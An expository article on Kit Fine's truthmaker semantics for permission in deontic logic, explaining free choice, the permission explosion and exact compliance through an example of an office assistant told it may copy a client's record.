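# Truthmaker semantics for permission: how it blocks unwanted inferences

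## How ordinary logic stretches a permission

Truthmaker semantics for permission is a method in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, for stating precisely what a permission allows and what it leaves out. Under rules of inference shared by many deontic logics, permission to do one thing can imply permission to do other things, some of which nobody meant to permit. Truthmaker semantics blocks many of these inferences by tying a permission to the actions that comply with it exactly, with nothing irrelevant added. The philosopher Kit Fine first developed this kind of semantics for commands, then extended it to permissions and obligations in *Compliance and Command II, Imperatives and Deontics* (2018).

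The unwanted inferences seldom cause trouble in conversation, because a sensible listener does not draw them. They matter more when someone writes rules for a reader who will apply them literally, as in a statute, a company's access policy or a computer program. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, notes that AI researchers are increasingly interested in agents that plan under deontic rules of this kind.

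An office assistant, human or software, is able to copy, send and delete a client's record. The manager's only instruction is "You may copy the record." Nobody would take this as permission to delete the record, or to copy it and then delete it. But an assistant that reasoned by widely accepted logical rules could derive both permissions.

### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic has two main operators. P(A) means "A is permitted" and O(A) means "A is obligatory", where A describes something an agent might do, such as "the assistant copies the record". We can build longer descriptions with "and", "or" and "not". The "or" is inclusive, so "A or B" is true if A, B or both are true. A entails B if B is true in every possible case where A is true.

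The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave the subject its modern form in 1951, and logicians have since measured most proposals against a benchmark that they call standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it as ordinary propositional logic plus three principles for obligation:

- If O(if A then B) and O(A), then O(B).
- If O(A), then not O(not A). In other words, obligations never conflict.
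- If A is a theorem of the logic, then O(A) is a theorem too.

Few logicians defend the principle about theorems on its merits, but it is technically convenient. Permission is defined as the absence of a contrary obligation. P(A) is short for "not O(not A)", so an action is permitted exactly when there is no obligation to refrain from it.

The same system has a semantics based on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to each world, at least one world is ideal, meaning that everything obligatory holds in it. O(A) is true if A is true in all the ideal worlds, and P(A) is true if A is true in at least one of them. If A is true in none of them, A is forbidden.

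These clauses imply closure under logical consequence: if A is permitted (or obligatory) and A entails B, then B is permitted (or obligatory) too. Suppose that A is permitted and entails B. Then A is true in some ideal world, and B is true there as well, so B is permitted. The argument for obligation is the same, with "every ideal world" in place of "some ideal world". The axioms give the same result by a slightly longer route. If A entails B, then "not B" entails "not A", so an obligation to refrain from B would bring with it an obligation to refrain from A. If A is permitted, there is no obligation to refrain from A, so there is none to refrain from B, and B is permitted.

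Closure often gives sensible results. For example, an assistant who must copy and send the record must copy it. But closure also applies when B is weaker than A in a way nobody would think to mention, and these cases cause problems.

### Ross's letter

Alf Ross raised the earliest and best-known objection to closure in 1941. Suppose someone ought to mail a letter. "The letter is mailed" entails "the letter is mailed or burned", because "A or B" is true whenever A is. By closure, it is therefore obligatory to mail the letter or burn it. A person can fulfil this obligation by burning the letter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontic logic imagines someone who does so taking some credit for it.

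The inference can go wrong even when the added option is permitted, so the problem is not only that burning the letter is forbidden. Fusco (2015), in *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice*, cites an example from the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord. Ralph ought to pay back a loan, and it is perfectly fine for him to go to the movies. It still sounds wrong to conclude that Ralph ought to pay back the loan or go to the movies, because this wrongly suggests that going to the movies would fulfill his duty.

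Ross's case has a counterpart for permission. In Shi's example, a child may eat an apple, so by closure the child may eat an apple or drink alcohol. Most people would reject that conclusion, but standard deontic logic implies it. A defender of the system can make it less alarming by pointing out that, in terms of ideal worlds, P(A or B) is true exactly when P(A) or P(B) is true. The conclusion then means only that at least one of the two is allowed, not which one. That is correct, but nearly useless to a child who wants to know what to do.

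### Free choice, and two kinds of permission

People rarely use "may" with "or" in this uninformative way. Von Wright pointed out in 1968 that someone who says "you may work or relax" normally permits both working and relaxing, and leaves the choice to the listener. Hans Kamp took up the problem in 1973, and a large literature has followed. In Fusco's example, a host tells a guest that they may have the gin or the whiskey, then shouts that whiskey is not allowed when the guest reaches for it. The host seems to have contradicted the earlier offer.

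This is the free choice inference:

P(A or B) implies P(A) and P(B).

The conclusion is a pair of separate permissions, not P(A and B), a permission to do both. A guest who may have the gin or the whiskey has not thereby been given permission to drink both, and most speakers take the offer to leave this open or even to rule it out. Fusco suggests a conditional paraphrase that respects this limit, in which the whiskey is allowed if the guest does not take the gin, and the gin is allowed if the guest does not take the whiskey.

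The free choice inference is not valid in standard deontic logic. Suppose there is only one ideal world, and in it the assistant copies the record and does not delete it. "The assistant copies the record or deletes it" is true in that world, so copying-or-deleting is permitted. But the assistant does not delete the record in any ideal world, so deleting it is forbidden.

One common diagnosis is that "permitted" covers two notions. An action is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it, and strictly permitted if the rules positively allow it. Much of the literature calls the second notion "strong permission". Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, distinguish the two by what is needed to establish them. Weak permission requires only showing that there is no obligation to refrain, while strict permission requires a norm that explicitly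 grants it. If the office has no rule about copying, the assistant is weakly but not strictly permitted to copy the record. If the rules are consistent once any conflicts among them are settled, strict permission implies weak permission, but not the reverse.

Standard deontic logic defines permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, so its P expresses weak permission. Free choice seems to belong with strict permission, since a person who offers a choice is positively granting something. There is also a simple way to put the contrast in terms of possible worlds, which Shi traces to Johan van Benthem's work of 1979. Let d stand for "all normative demands are met". Then:

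- A is weakly permitted if it is possible that A and d are both true. At least one way of doing A meets all the demands.
- A is strictly permitted if it is necessary that if A is true, d is true. Every way of doing A meets all the demands.

Free choice is valid under this definition of strict permission. If every case of copying or sending meets the demands, then so does every case of copying and every case of sending. The definition differs slightly from Governatori and Rotolo's, which depends on what the norms explicitly state rather than on how every possible case would turn out. Still, this definition is the obvious candidate for anyone who wants both free choice and possible worlds, and its weakness becomes clear only when we work out the logical consequences of free choice.

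### From one permission to every permission

Free choice describes how people talk, but adding it to standard deontic logic as a further principle has disastrous results, as Governatori and Rotolo show in four lines. Let A and B be any two actions.

1. A entails "A or B". (Propositional logic.)
2. P(A) implies P(A or B). (Line 1 and closure.)
3. P(A or B) implies P(A) and P(B). (Free choice.)
4. P(A) implies P(B). (Lines 2 and 3.)

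Since B was arbitrary, a single permission implies every other permission. In the office example, the assistant may copy the record. Copying the record entails copying it or deleting it, so by closure the assistant may copy it or delete it. By free choice, the assistant may delete it. The argument requires no connection between copying and deleting, so it would also yield permission to send the record to a newspaper.

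Governatori and Rotolo call this the permission explosion problem. It also eliminates obligations, because if everything is permitted, then so is refraining from any action, and an action one may refrain from is not obligatory. In an example they quote from the literature, a customer who may order soup therefore has no duty to pay the bill. In standard deontic logic, the principle about theorems guarantees that something is always obligatory. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so by the four lines everything is permitted, and so nothing is obligatory. Adding free choice to standard deontic logic therefore makes it inconsistent, even if no one has issued any instructions.

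Treating permission as independent of obligation, instead of defining it as "not obligatory not to", does not by itself prevent the explosion. Governatori and Rotolo observe that the derivation makes no real use of that definition and needs only free choice and closure for P itself.

Keeping free choice therefore requires either changing the logic of "and" and "or", or abandoning closure. There are strong independent grounds for abandoning closure. As Governatori and Rotolo argue, strict permissions come from explicit norms. If the only norm in force allows copying, no norm permits "copying or deleting". Line 2 of the derivation would then be wrong about the rules even if nothing unwanted followed from it.

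### From an act to the act with something added

Dropping closure stops the explosion, but it does not stop a subtler inference that needs only a much weaker rule, replacement of logical equivalents. Under this rule, if A and B entail each other, then P(A) and P(B) are either both true or both false. The rule looks hard to question, because two descriptions that are true in exactly the same cases seem to describe the same conduct, and a permission should not depend on which of them the manager wrote down.

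But consider the descriptions "A" and "A, or A and B". If A is true, then "A, or A and B" is true because its left half is. Conversely, if "A, or A and B" is true, then A is true whichever half makes it so. The descriptions are therefore equivalent, whatever B may be. Now the derivation:

1. A is logically equivalent to "A, or A and B". (Propositional logic.)
2. P(A) implies P(A, or A and B). (Line 1 and replacement of equivalents.)
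3. P(A, or A and B) implies P(A) and P(A and B). (Free choice.)
4. P(A) implies P(A and B). (Lines 2 and 3.)

An unwanted permission can be derived without using closure. The assistant may copy the record. "The assistant copies the record" is logically equivalent to "the assistant copies the record, or copies the record and deletes it". So the assistant may copy the record, or copy it and delete it. By free choice, the assistant may then copy the record and delete it.

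This result is milder than the explosion, since it permits the assistant to delete the record only in combination with something already allowed. But an assistant who wanted to delete the record would only have to copy it as well. In general, permission passes from any action to every more specific version of it. If B entails A, then A is equivalent to "A or B", so free choice lets us infer P(B) from P(A). Shi gives this reversed form of closure as the characteristic rule of strong permission. Governatori and Rotolo mention a similar medical example from the literature, in which a patient with stomach trouble who is allowed one cookie turns out to be allowed more than one, because eating several cookies is one way of eating a cookie.

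The possible-worlds definition of strict permission has this difficulty. If every way of copying the record meets all the demands, then copying it while deleting it meets them too. The manager who wants to protect the record must therefore say that copying is not strictly permitted, because one way of copying it involves deletion, which breaks the rules. Since almost any ordinary action can accompany something forbidden, almost every ordinary permission is either false or far too generous on this definition.

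### Why the remedy is hyperintensional

The derivation from copying to copying-and-deleting rests on three disputed principles: the equivalence in line 1, replacement of equivalents, and free choice. Some logicians use non-classical connectives for which the equivalence fails. Others restrict free choice to options that nothing forbids, or explain it as something listeners infer from the conversation rather than as part of what "may" and "or" mean. But someone who accepts ordinary propositional logic as a theory of truth and wants unrestricted free choice as a rule of inference can block the derivation only by giving up replacement.

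Giving up replacement is a larger step than giving up closure, because possible-worlds semantics can do without closure but not without replacement. Neighbourhood semantics, a flexible variant of the possible-worlds approach, assigns each world a list of sets of worlds in place of ideal worlds. An operator applies truly to A at a world if the set of worlds where A is true is on that world's list. Closure can fail because "copy or delete" is true in a larger set of worlds than "copy", and the larger set may not be on the list even when the smaller one is. But "copy" and "copy, or copy and delete" are true in the same worlds, so any semantics that identifies the content of a permission with a set of worlds must allow both or neither.

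An operator is hyperintensional if it can treat two sentences differently even when they are true in exactly the same possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) contrasts such operators with two more familiar kinds. "Not" is extensional because whether "not A" is true depends only on whether A is true. "Necessarily" is intensional because it can distinguish between two true sentences, but not between sentences that are true in all the same worlds. M. J. Cresswell introduced the term "hyperintensional" in 1975 for positions in a sentence where swapping logical equivalents can change the truth value, and philosophers now apply it to necessary equivalence of any kind.

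Permission would not be unusual in this respect, since the encyclopedia lists belief, knowledge, explanation and much else as plausible cases. One of its examples is very close to the problem of the record. Someone who sees that Mary is eating an ice cream need not also see that she is eating it while John either has some chips or has none, because John may be out of sight. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but only the longer one mentions John.

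In ordinary logic, "the assistant copies the record" is equivalent to "the assistant copies the record and deletes it, or copies the record and does not delete it". But a manager who says "you may copy the record" has not mentioned deletion, while a manager who says "you may copy the record and delete it, or copy it and not delete it" has offered deletion as an option. The two descriptions of what the assistant does are true in the same possible worlds but present different options, and free choice operates on those options. Fine argues more generally in *Permission and Possible Worlds* (2014) that if statements of permission are to guide action, no possible-worlds account of their truth can be correct.

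Governatori and Rotolo, who keep replacement, describe some of the problems with dropping it. Suppose that P(not A) is short for "not O(not not A)". Without replacement, O(A) and O(not not A) are no longer guaranteed to agree, so an obligation to send the record is no longer guaranteed to be incompatible with a permission not to send it. Any acceptable logic must exclude that combination, and a hyperintensional logic must do so some other way. Governatori and Rotolo also doubt a standard complaint against replacement, that it makes "you may eat an apple or not" equivalent to "you may sell a house or not". They think the oddity comes from granting permission for a logical truth, not from the rule. This is a fair reply to that complaint, but it doesn't apply to the record example, because copying a record is not a logical truth and the unwanted permission to copy and delete it still follows.

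A hyperintensional logic must still allow some replacements. "Copy and send" and "send and copy" should be interchangeable, at least where order does not matter. The logic therefore needs a notion of content that is finer than a set of worlds but coarser than the wording. One proposal is to define content by truthmakers, the particular states or actions that make a description true.

### Eight test inferences

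The cases so far suggest judging any logic of permission by which of the following inferences it licenses. Each inference comes with the verdict that people usually look for if they want free choice and want permissions to cover only what their authors meant.

1. From P(A or B) to P(A): keep. Someone who may copy the record or send it may copy it. By the same principle, since the order of the options is irrelevant, that person may send it. Standard deontic logic fails this test.

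2. From P(A) to P(A or B): block. Permission to copy the record is not permission to copy it or delete it. Once free choice is in place, allowing this inference makes everything permitted.

3. From P(A) to P(A and B): block. Permission to copy the record is not permission to copy it and delete it. Standard deontic logic passes this test, because an ideal world with copying need not contain any deleting, whereas the possible-worlds definition of strict permission fails it.

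4. From P(A) to P(B), for any B that is logically equivalent to A: block. The target is the unrestricted rule. Particular replacements, such as "send and copy" for "copy and send", may be harmless, and a logic can still allow them.

5. From P(A) and P(B) to P(A and B): block. Governatori and Rotolo describe a shop whose customers may exchange an ill-fitting item or keep it and take a partial refund, but may not do both. Likewise, the manager may be content for the assistant to send the record, and content for the assistant to delete it, while objecting to the two together.

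6. From P(A and B) to P(A): disputed. Permission to send the record and copy it seems to include permission to send it, but permission to copy the record and delete it may depend on the copy being made, in which case it gives no permission to delete the record alone.

7. From O(A) to O(A or B): disputed. Some logicians regard Ross's conclusion about the letter as true but misleading to assert, since anyone who mails the letter does mail it or burn it, while others hear it as a different obligation that burning the letter would satisfy.

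8. From O(A) to P(A): disputed. It seems absurd to require what one does not allow, but the inference is doubtful where obligations conflict, as when someone has promised one friend to attend a meeting and another friend to stay away, and also where P means strict permission, since a duty to send the record does not make every way of sending it acceptable.

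## Describing actions and what exactly complies with an instruction

When a manager tells an assistant "You may copy the record", the permission concerns only copying. A possible world specifies whether the assistant copies the record, but also whether the assistant deletes it and everything else that happens in the office. Describing permitted conduct by a set of worlds therefore brings in much that the manager never considered. Fine instead describes an instruction by the actions that carry it out, which need not include anything beyond what the instruction requires.

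### Eve and the forbidden apple

Fine opens *Permission and Possible Worlds* with a story that begins his case against possible worlds, and Corazzon quotes it in *Kit Fine. Annotated Bibliography (Fourth Part)*. God has placed infinitely many apples, a₁, a₂, a₃, ..., in Alternative Eden, and tells Eve that she may eat infinitely many of them. She supposes that she may eat all of them, all but one, or every other one. Then she thinks of another apple, a₀, which grows on the Tree of Knowledge in the original Eden. One apple more or less cannot make the difference between a finite and an infinite selection, so eating infinitely many of a₁, a₂, a₃, ... is logically equivalent to eating infinitely many of a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃, ....

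If permission respects logical equivalence, God might as well have used the second description. Eve would then be permitted to eat a₀ together with infinitely many of the others, so she eats it. Fine concludes that nothing in God's actual words justified her doing so.

This argument resembles the one that led from copying to copying and deleting, but it is harder to dismiss. A defender of possible worlds might blame the trouble in the earlier argument on the odd phrase "copy, or copy and delete", whose second half is redundant. The descriptions in this story contain no "or" and no redundancy. The argument assumes only that someone who may eat infinitely many of certain apples may choose which ones.

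A defender could reject that assumption. On the standard possible-worlds account, God's statement means only that there is a permissible world where Eve eats infinitely many of the apples, so nothing follows about a₀. But nothing follows about any other selection either. The only permissible world might be one where she eats every second apple. Eve would know that some infinite selection is allowed but not which one, so she could not act on the permission. Fine's conclusion therefore depends on the condition that permissions are to guide action. Someone who thinks the guidance comes from what a cooperative speaker conveys, and not from the truth of the statement, can still resist that conclusion.

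Yablo (2021), in *World Domination in Decision Theory and Formal Epistemology*, turns the story into a choice between two options. One special apple now grows among infinitely many ordinary ones. A player who eats almost all the ordinary apples (all but finitely many) wins a penny, and one who also eats the special apple wins a million dollars. Option A is to eat almost all the apples, and option B is to eat almost all the ordinary apples. The two options are true in the same worlds, yet Yablo holds that A is better because some ways of doing A win the million and no way of doing B does.

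Yablo supports this ranking with two principles. First, options that can be carried out in exactly the same ways are equally good. Second, if X is better than Y, then "X or Y" is better than Y, unless "X or Y" and Y can be carried out in the same ways. A can be carried out in exactly the same ways as "B, or eat almost all the apples including the special one". The second of those alternatives is better than B, so A is better than B.

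One can object that a player who chooses B might also eat the special apple, since B does not rule it out. Yablo ranks options by what they include and ignores what might accompany them. That is debatable in a theory of choice, but it is a natural way to read a permission. If someone is told they may eat the ordinary apples, the fact that nobody mentioned the special one does not give them permission to eat it.

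### Building an action space

Fine worked out the actions-first approach for commands in *Compliance and Command I, Categorical Imperatives* (2018). Elgin, in *Compliance and Conjunction*, gives a compact version of it. The starting point is an action space, which is a set of actions together with the relation "is part of". The relation obeys three conditions:

- Every action is part of itself.
- If a is part of b and b is part of a, then a and b are the same action.
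- If a is part of b and b is part of e, then a is part of e.

Any actions in the space can combine. The fusion of a and b, written a ⊔ b, is the action that consists of just a and b. More exactly, it has both as parts and is part of every action that has both as parts. There is only one such action, because any two would be parts of each other, and actions that are parts of each other are the same. Order and repetition therefore make no difference: a ⊔ b is b ⊔ a, and a ⊔ a is a. If it matters whether the assistant copies the record before or after sending it, the two must be represented as different actions in the space.

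The space also contains the null action, □, which consists in doing nothing in particular. It is part of every action, and fusing it with another action leaves that action unchanged.

For the office assistant, let c be copying the record, s sending it and d deleting it. The assistant can also refrain from each of these, so we add the omissions c̄ (not copying), s̄ (not sending) and d̄ (not deleting). An omission differs from the null action □, because performing d̄ leaves the record undeleted, while □ leaves open what happens to it.

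A fusion of these six basic actions can include or leave out each one, so there are 2⁶ = 64 fusions, counting □, which leaves out all six. This count assumes that no basic action is part of a fusion of the others. If sending the record always involved making a copy, c would be part of s, and there would be fewer than 64.

Some of these fusions are impossible to perform. The action d ⊔ d̄, for example, consists of deleting the record and not deleting it. For each of copying, sending and deleting, a consistent fusion includes the action, its omission, or neither. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 consistent fusions, and the other 37 each contain some action along with its omission. Only eight of the 27 include either the action or its omission in all three cases. One of these is c ⊔ s̄ ⊔ d̄, in which the assistant copies the record and neither sends nor deletes it. These eight serve as the possible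 worlds in the example. A possible-worlds semantics can use only these eight, whereas an action semantics can also use smaller actions such as c.

The omissions are the most questionable part of this construction. Elgin notes that Fine's treatment of negative commands assumes that omissions count as actions. In *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism* (2026), Fine and Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher who defends possible-worlds semantics, disagree about a more general version of this assumption. Williamson grants that it is fairly clear what makes an "or" statement or an "and" statement true, but finds it less clear what makes it true that it is not snowing. It could be a negative fact, or it could be a positive fact that is incompatible with snow, though the second answer requires an account of incompatibility. Williamson doubts that truthmaker theorists have solved this problem, which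 troubled Bertrand Russell a century ago. Fine replies that truthmaker semantics is a theory of meaning, not of what ultimately exists, so it can simply accept that the negative fact makes the sentence true. What counts as a truthmaker also depends partly on context.

That reply seems good enough for a single record, since the manager and the assistant both know what counts as not deleting it. General prohibitions are harder, as Williamson's example "there are no dragons" shows. We could check that each thing in the universe is not a dragon, but we would also have to add that nothing else exists, which is another negative claim of the same kind. Similarly, an assistant complies with "delete no record" by performing one omission for each record, but only if the list of records is complete. Fine answers that no extra claim is necessary when the range of things is fixed. A working office keeps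 receiving new records, so whoever writes the rule has to update the list.

### Exact compliance

An action exactly complies with an instruction if it fulfils the instruction and no part of the action is irrelevant to doing so. The action is then an exact truthmaker for the instruction. In Elgin's example, shutting the door and opening the window does not exactly comply with "Shut the door", although one part of it, shutting the door, does. Similarly, c exactly complies with "copy the record", but c ⊔ d does not.

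Exact compliance is stricter than the everyday notion of obedience. If the manager orders the assistant to copy the record, and the assistant copies it and then deletes it, the assistant has still obeyed the order. In Fine's terms, what the assistant did contains a complying action. This looser relation is often all that matters for a command, because the manager wants the copy made. But a manager who permits the copying does not thereby permit every action that includes it.

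Yablo defends the strict notion with a game about two switches. He suggests that flipping both switches is not a way of flipping the left one, just as flipping the left one within five miles of a burning barn is not. Neither the barn nor the right switch contributes to the truth of "you flip the left switch".

The looser relation, containing a complying part, cannot replace exact compliance here because it does not distinguish "copy" from "copy, or copy and delete". Of the 64 fusions, 32 contain c (9 of them consistent), and these are exactly the actions that contain something complying with "copy". They are also exactly the actions that contain something complying with "copy, or copy and delete", because any action that contains c ⊔ d also contains c.

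Fine takes exact truthmaking as basic and argues that inexact truthmaking, in which a state may have irrelevant parts, can be defined from it but not vice versa. Michael Deigan argues the opposite in *A Plea for Inexact Truthmaking* (2020), according to the abstract on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for Fine's 2014 paper. Deigan's definition would have to use more than the list of 32 actions, since that list is the same for both instructions.

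### Clauses for "not", "and" and "or"

Let C, S and D be the instructions to copy, send and delete the record. We stipulate that c is the only action that exactly complies with C and c̄ is the only action that exactly contravenes it, and similarly for S and D. The author of the rules has to judge how finely to distinguish actions. An office that distinguishes copying to its own server from copying to a memory stick should replace c with two actions, each of which would comply with C. Fine calls an instruction definite if exactly one action complies with it, so C is definite in the simple version but not in the more detailed one.

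Once the basic instructions have their complying and contravening actions, the following clauses determine those of every longer instruction:

- An action complies with "not A" if it contravenes A, and contravenes "not A" if it complies with A.
- An action complies with "A and B" if it is the fusion of an action that complies with A and an action that complies with B. It contravenes "A and B" if it contravenes A or contravenes B.
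- An action complies with "A or B" if it complies with A or complies with B. It contravenes "A or B" if it is the fusion of an action that contravenes A and an action that contravenes B.

Elgin rejects the clause for "and", because some actions cannot be divided into the parts it requires, but still describes the semantics as extremely intuitive. For example, refraining from copying (c̄) and refraining from deleting (d̄) each comply with "do not both copy and delete". Only their combination, c̄ ⊔ d̄, complies with "neither copy nor delete".

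Under the clause for "or", c ⊔ s is not among the actions that comply with "copy or send", because it is not one of the two options the manager named. But an assistant who does both has not disobeyed. The action c ⊔ s contains two complying actions, and it does not contravene the instruction, since the only way to do that is c̄ ⊔ s̄.

### Logical equivalents with different contents

We can now compare "copy" with the longer description that caused the trouble. Only c complies with C. Only d complies with D, so only c ⊔ d complies with "C and D". By the clause for "or", the actions that comply with "C, or C and D" are therefore c and c ⊔ d. The longer description has an option that includes deletion, which "copy" does not.

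Repeating an instruction can have a similar effect. To comply with "(C or S) and (C or S)", the assistant chooses c or s separately for each half and performs the fusion of the two choices. The possible results are c ⊔ c, c ⊔ s, s ⊔ c and s ⊔ s, which amount to three different actions: c, s and c ⊔ s.

The last column of the table shows in how many of the eight complete courses (those that settle all three questions) the assistant does what the instruction requires.

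| Instruction | Complying actions | Contravening actions | Complete courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | c | c̄ | 4 |
| copy, or copy and delete | c, c ⊔ d | c̄, c̄ ⊔ d̄ | 4 |
| copy and delete, or copy and not delete | c ⊔ d, c ⊔ d̄ | c̄, c̄ ⊔ d, c̄ ⊔ d̄, d ⊔ d̄ | 4 |
| copy or send | c, s | c̄ ⊔ s̄ | 6 |
| (copy or send) and (copy or send) | c, s, c ⊔ s | c̄ ⊔ s̄ | 6 |

The first three instructions are logically equivalent. The assistant fulfils each of them in the same four complete courses, so a possible-worlds semantics assigns them the same content, while truthmaker semantics assigns them three different contents. The last two instructions are also logically equivalent but differ in content. The impossible action d ⊔ d̄ appears in the third row because the clauses combine contravening actions even when no one could perform the result.

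Under the simpler clause for "or", repeating "copy or send" changes its content, which may seem a defect. A broader clause, under which c ⊔ s also complies with "copy or send", would avoid this. But it would also make doing both an option in every "or" instruction, so a permission to copy or send would extend to copying and sending together. A manager who wants to leave that combination out of the permission has reason to keep the simpler clause and accept the effect of repetition.

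Many familiar equivalences survive. "Copy and send" has the same content as "send and copy", "do not fail to copy" has the same content as "copy", and "copy, and send or delete" has the same content as "copy and send, or copy and delete". But some equivalences from classical logic fail. Only c and s ⊔ d comply with "copy, or send and delete", whereas c ⊔ s and c ⊔ d also comply with its classical equivalent, "(copy or send) and (copy or delete)". Someone who rewrote an access policy in this way would add the option of both copying and deleting.

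Fine defends such distinctions in the debate with a version of the copying example. Johnny is told that he may have ice cream. He reasons that this is equivalent to being allowed ice cream or ice cream with chocolate, and concludes that he may have both. On Fine's account, a sentence can be related to several facts, any of which would make it true. "Johnny is having ice cream" is related to one fact, while "Johnny is having ice cream or ice cream with chocolate" is related to two, so the sentences differ in content. Fine does not claim that each description of what Johnny eats corresponds to a different fact. The sentences differ in content even if facts that necessarily go together are identical and reality contains no distinctions beyond those that possible worlds can capture.

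Williamson suspects that arguments for hyperintensional distinctions often mistake features of language for features of the world. "Furze" and "gorse" name the same shrub. People accept "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" and reject "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze", although the two sentences mean the same. Williamson's explanation is that people judge a "because" statement by whether it would helpfully answer a question, a useful but unreliable rule of thumb.

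This warning is reasonable, but it does not clearly apply to the clauses above. If the manager says "duplicate" on Monday and "copy" on Tuesday, and c is the only action that complies with either, the two instructions have the same content. A change of wording matters only when it changes which actions comply. Fine replies similarly that the ice cream sentences differ in the facts they are related to, not just in phrasing.

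Williamson also objects that hyperintensional theories are complicated, and that the most fine-grained of them lead to the Russell–Myhill paradox about propositions unless they are restricted. The paradox does not arise in the office example, where every content is drawn from just 64 actions. The complaint about complexity is harder to answer. Eight worlds give 2⁸, or 256, sets of worlds as possible contents, while 64 actions give 2⁶⁴ sets of complying actions, or about 18 billion billion. Fine and Williamson agree that simplicity counts in favour of a theory, but Williamson is quicker to distrust an apparent counterexample to a simple theory that otherwise works well. How much the extra detail is worth depends on how seriously one takes cases like Eve's and Johnny's.

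### When one instruction entails another

Fine's entailment between instructions, as Elgin states it, has two conditions. Instruction A entails instruction B if:

1. every action that complies with A contains an action that complies with B, and
2. every action that complies with B is part of an action that complies with A.

The first condition resembles ordinary entailment because it ensures that anyone who carries out A also does something that carries out B. The second ensures that each way of carrying out B contributes to some way of carrying out A.

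In Ross's example, let p be posting the letter and b burning it, and suppose that only p complies with "post the letter". Both p and b comply with "post the letter or burn it". The first condition holds because p contains p, but the second fails because b is not part of p, so "post the letter" does not entail "post the letter or burn it". This fits the intuitive objection to Ross's inference, that burning the letter does nothing towards posting it. If entailment required only the first condition, the inference would be valid.

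"Copy and send" does entail "copy", because its only complying action, c ⊔ s, contains c. The instruction also entails "copy or send", because c and s are both parts of c ⊔ s. So adding an "or" is harmless when the instruction already requires both alternatives.

Two instructions can also be logically equivalent even though only one entails the other. "Copy, or copy and delete" entails "copy", because c is part of both c and c ⊔ d. But "copy" does not entail "copy, or copy and delete", because c ⊔ d is not part of c. So the step the assistant used to bring in deletion is invalid for instructions.

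"Copy or send" does not entail "copy", because sending (s) complies with the first and does not contain copying (c). This is the right result for commands, since an assistant who has to copy or send the record does not have to copy it. But someone who may copy or send the record may copy it, so the logic of permission cannot simply use the entailments between instructions. Fine therefore gives permission its own truth condition, which depends on the actions that comply with the instruction and on a code of conduct, which is a set of ideal courses of action.

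## Stating when something is permitted

Suppose the manager is content for the assistant to copy the client's record or to send it, but does not want the assistant to do both. The manager has imposed no duties and not mentioned deletion. A code of conduct with three ideal actions, {□, c, s}, represents this policy. The assistant may do nothing in particular (□), copy the record (c) or send it (s).

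Fine's truth condition for permission, from *Compliance and Command II*, is:

P(A) is true if every action that complies with A is part of some ideal action in the code.

"Copy" is permitted because only c complies with it, and c is part of itself. "Copy or send" is permitted because c and s each appear in the code. "Delete" is not permitted because d is not part of □, c or s. "Copy and send" is not permitted either, because c ⊔ s is not part of any of the three.

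### What belongs in the code

*An Object-Based Truthmaker Semantics for Modals* (Moltmann 2018) summarizes Fine's account, in which every ideal action must be both permissible and adequate. An action is permissible if it breaks no rule, and adequate if it fulfills all the agent's obligations. The null action □ is adequate only when the agent has no obligations, as in this example.

The code must also be nonempty and convex. An empty code would permit nothing, because no action could be part of an ideal one. Convexity means that any action between two ideal actions is also ideal. If a and b are in the code, a is part of e, and e is part of b, then e must be in the code too. This is because e discharges every obligation by containing a, which already does so, and e breaks no rule because it is part of b, which breaks none. The claim that e breaks no rule assumes that any part of a permissible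 action is itself permissible, which not everyone accepts.

Adding the actions that convexity requires never changes a permission. Anything that is part of an added action e is also part of the ideal action b, so it was already part of an ideal action. For example, {□, c ⊔ s} is not convex, because c and s lie between its two members. But copying is already permitted, because c is part of c ⊔ s and the truth condition covers parts of ideal actions. Convexity only brings the list of ideal actions into line with that condition.

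The manager decides which particular actions are acceptable, and the truth condition then determines which descriptions of conduct the assistant may rely on. The truth condition doesn't help the manager make that decision, so explaining permission in terms of permissible actions is not circular, though it may look that way.

### Why every way of complying counts

In standard deontic logic, A is permitted if it is true in at least one ideal world. Fine's condition instead requires every way of doing A to be part of some ideal action. This requirement makes a permission usable. If Eve may eat infinitely many of the apples, for example, then any selection that exactly complies is acceptable.

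The change also explains why inferences about permission differ from entailments between instructions. Of the two conditions for A to entail B, the second is enough for permission to pass from A to B. This condition is that every action complying with B is part of an action complying with A. If A is permitted, every action complying with A is part of an ideal action, so every action complying with B is too, and B is permitted. So permission to copy or send includes permission to copy, although "copy or send" does not entail "copy".

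The drawback is that a single unacceptable way of doing A makes P(A) false. Suppose the office distinguishes copying to its own server (c₁) from copying to a memory stick (c₂), and only copying to the server is acceptable. The code is {□, c₁, s}. "Copy to the server" is permitted, but "copy" is not, because c₂ also complies with "copy" and is not part of any ideal action. Yet a manager in this office could easily say "you may copy the record" and expect the assistant to know that memory sticks are not allowed. This strictness is mostly welcome to someone writing rules that others will apply literally, because it exposes permissions that are wider than the author intended. But the account is too strict for ordinary speech unless we assume that context has already narrowed down what counts as copying.

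Fine also has a weak version of permission, which replaces "part of" with "compatible with":

A is weakly permitted if every action that complies with A is compatible with some ideal action in the code.

Two actions are compatible if someone could perform their fusion. Under the code {□, c, s}, deleting the record (d) is weakly permitted because it is compatible with □. A manager who wants to rule out deletion can add the omission d̄ to every ideal action, which gives {d̄, c ⊔ d̄, s ⊔ d̄}. Deletion is incompatible with all three of these actions, so it is no longer weakly permitted. The new code also obliges the assistant not to delete the record, since every ideal action includes d̄.

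If the ideal actions are possible, any part of an ideal action is compatible with that action, so whatever is permitted in Fine's main sense is also weakly permitted. Weak permission differs from permission in standard deontic logic because, as in Fine's main sense, its condition must hold for every way of complying. Under the code that rules out deletion, "copy or delete" is not weakly permitted, but standard deontic logic would permit it because copying is permitted.

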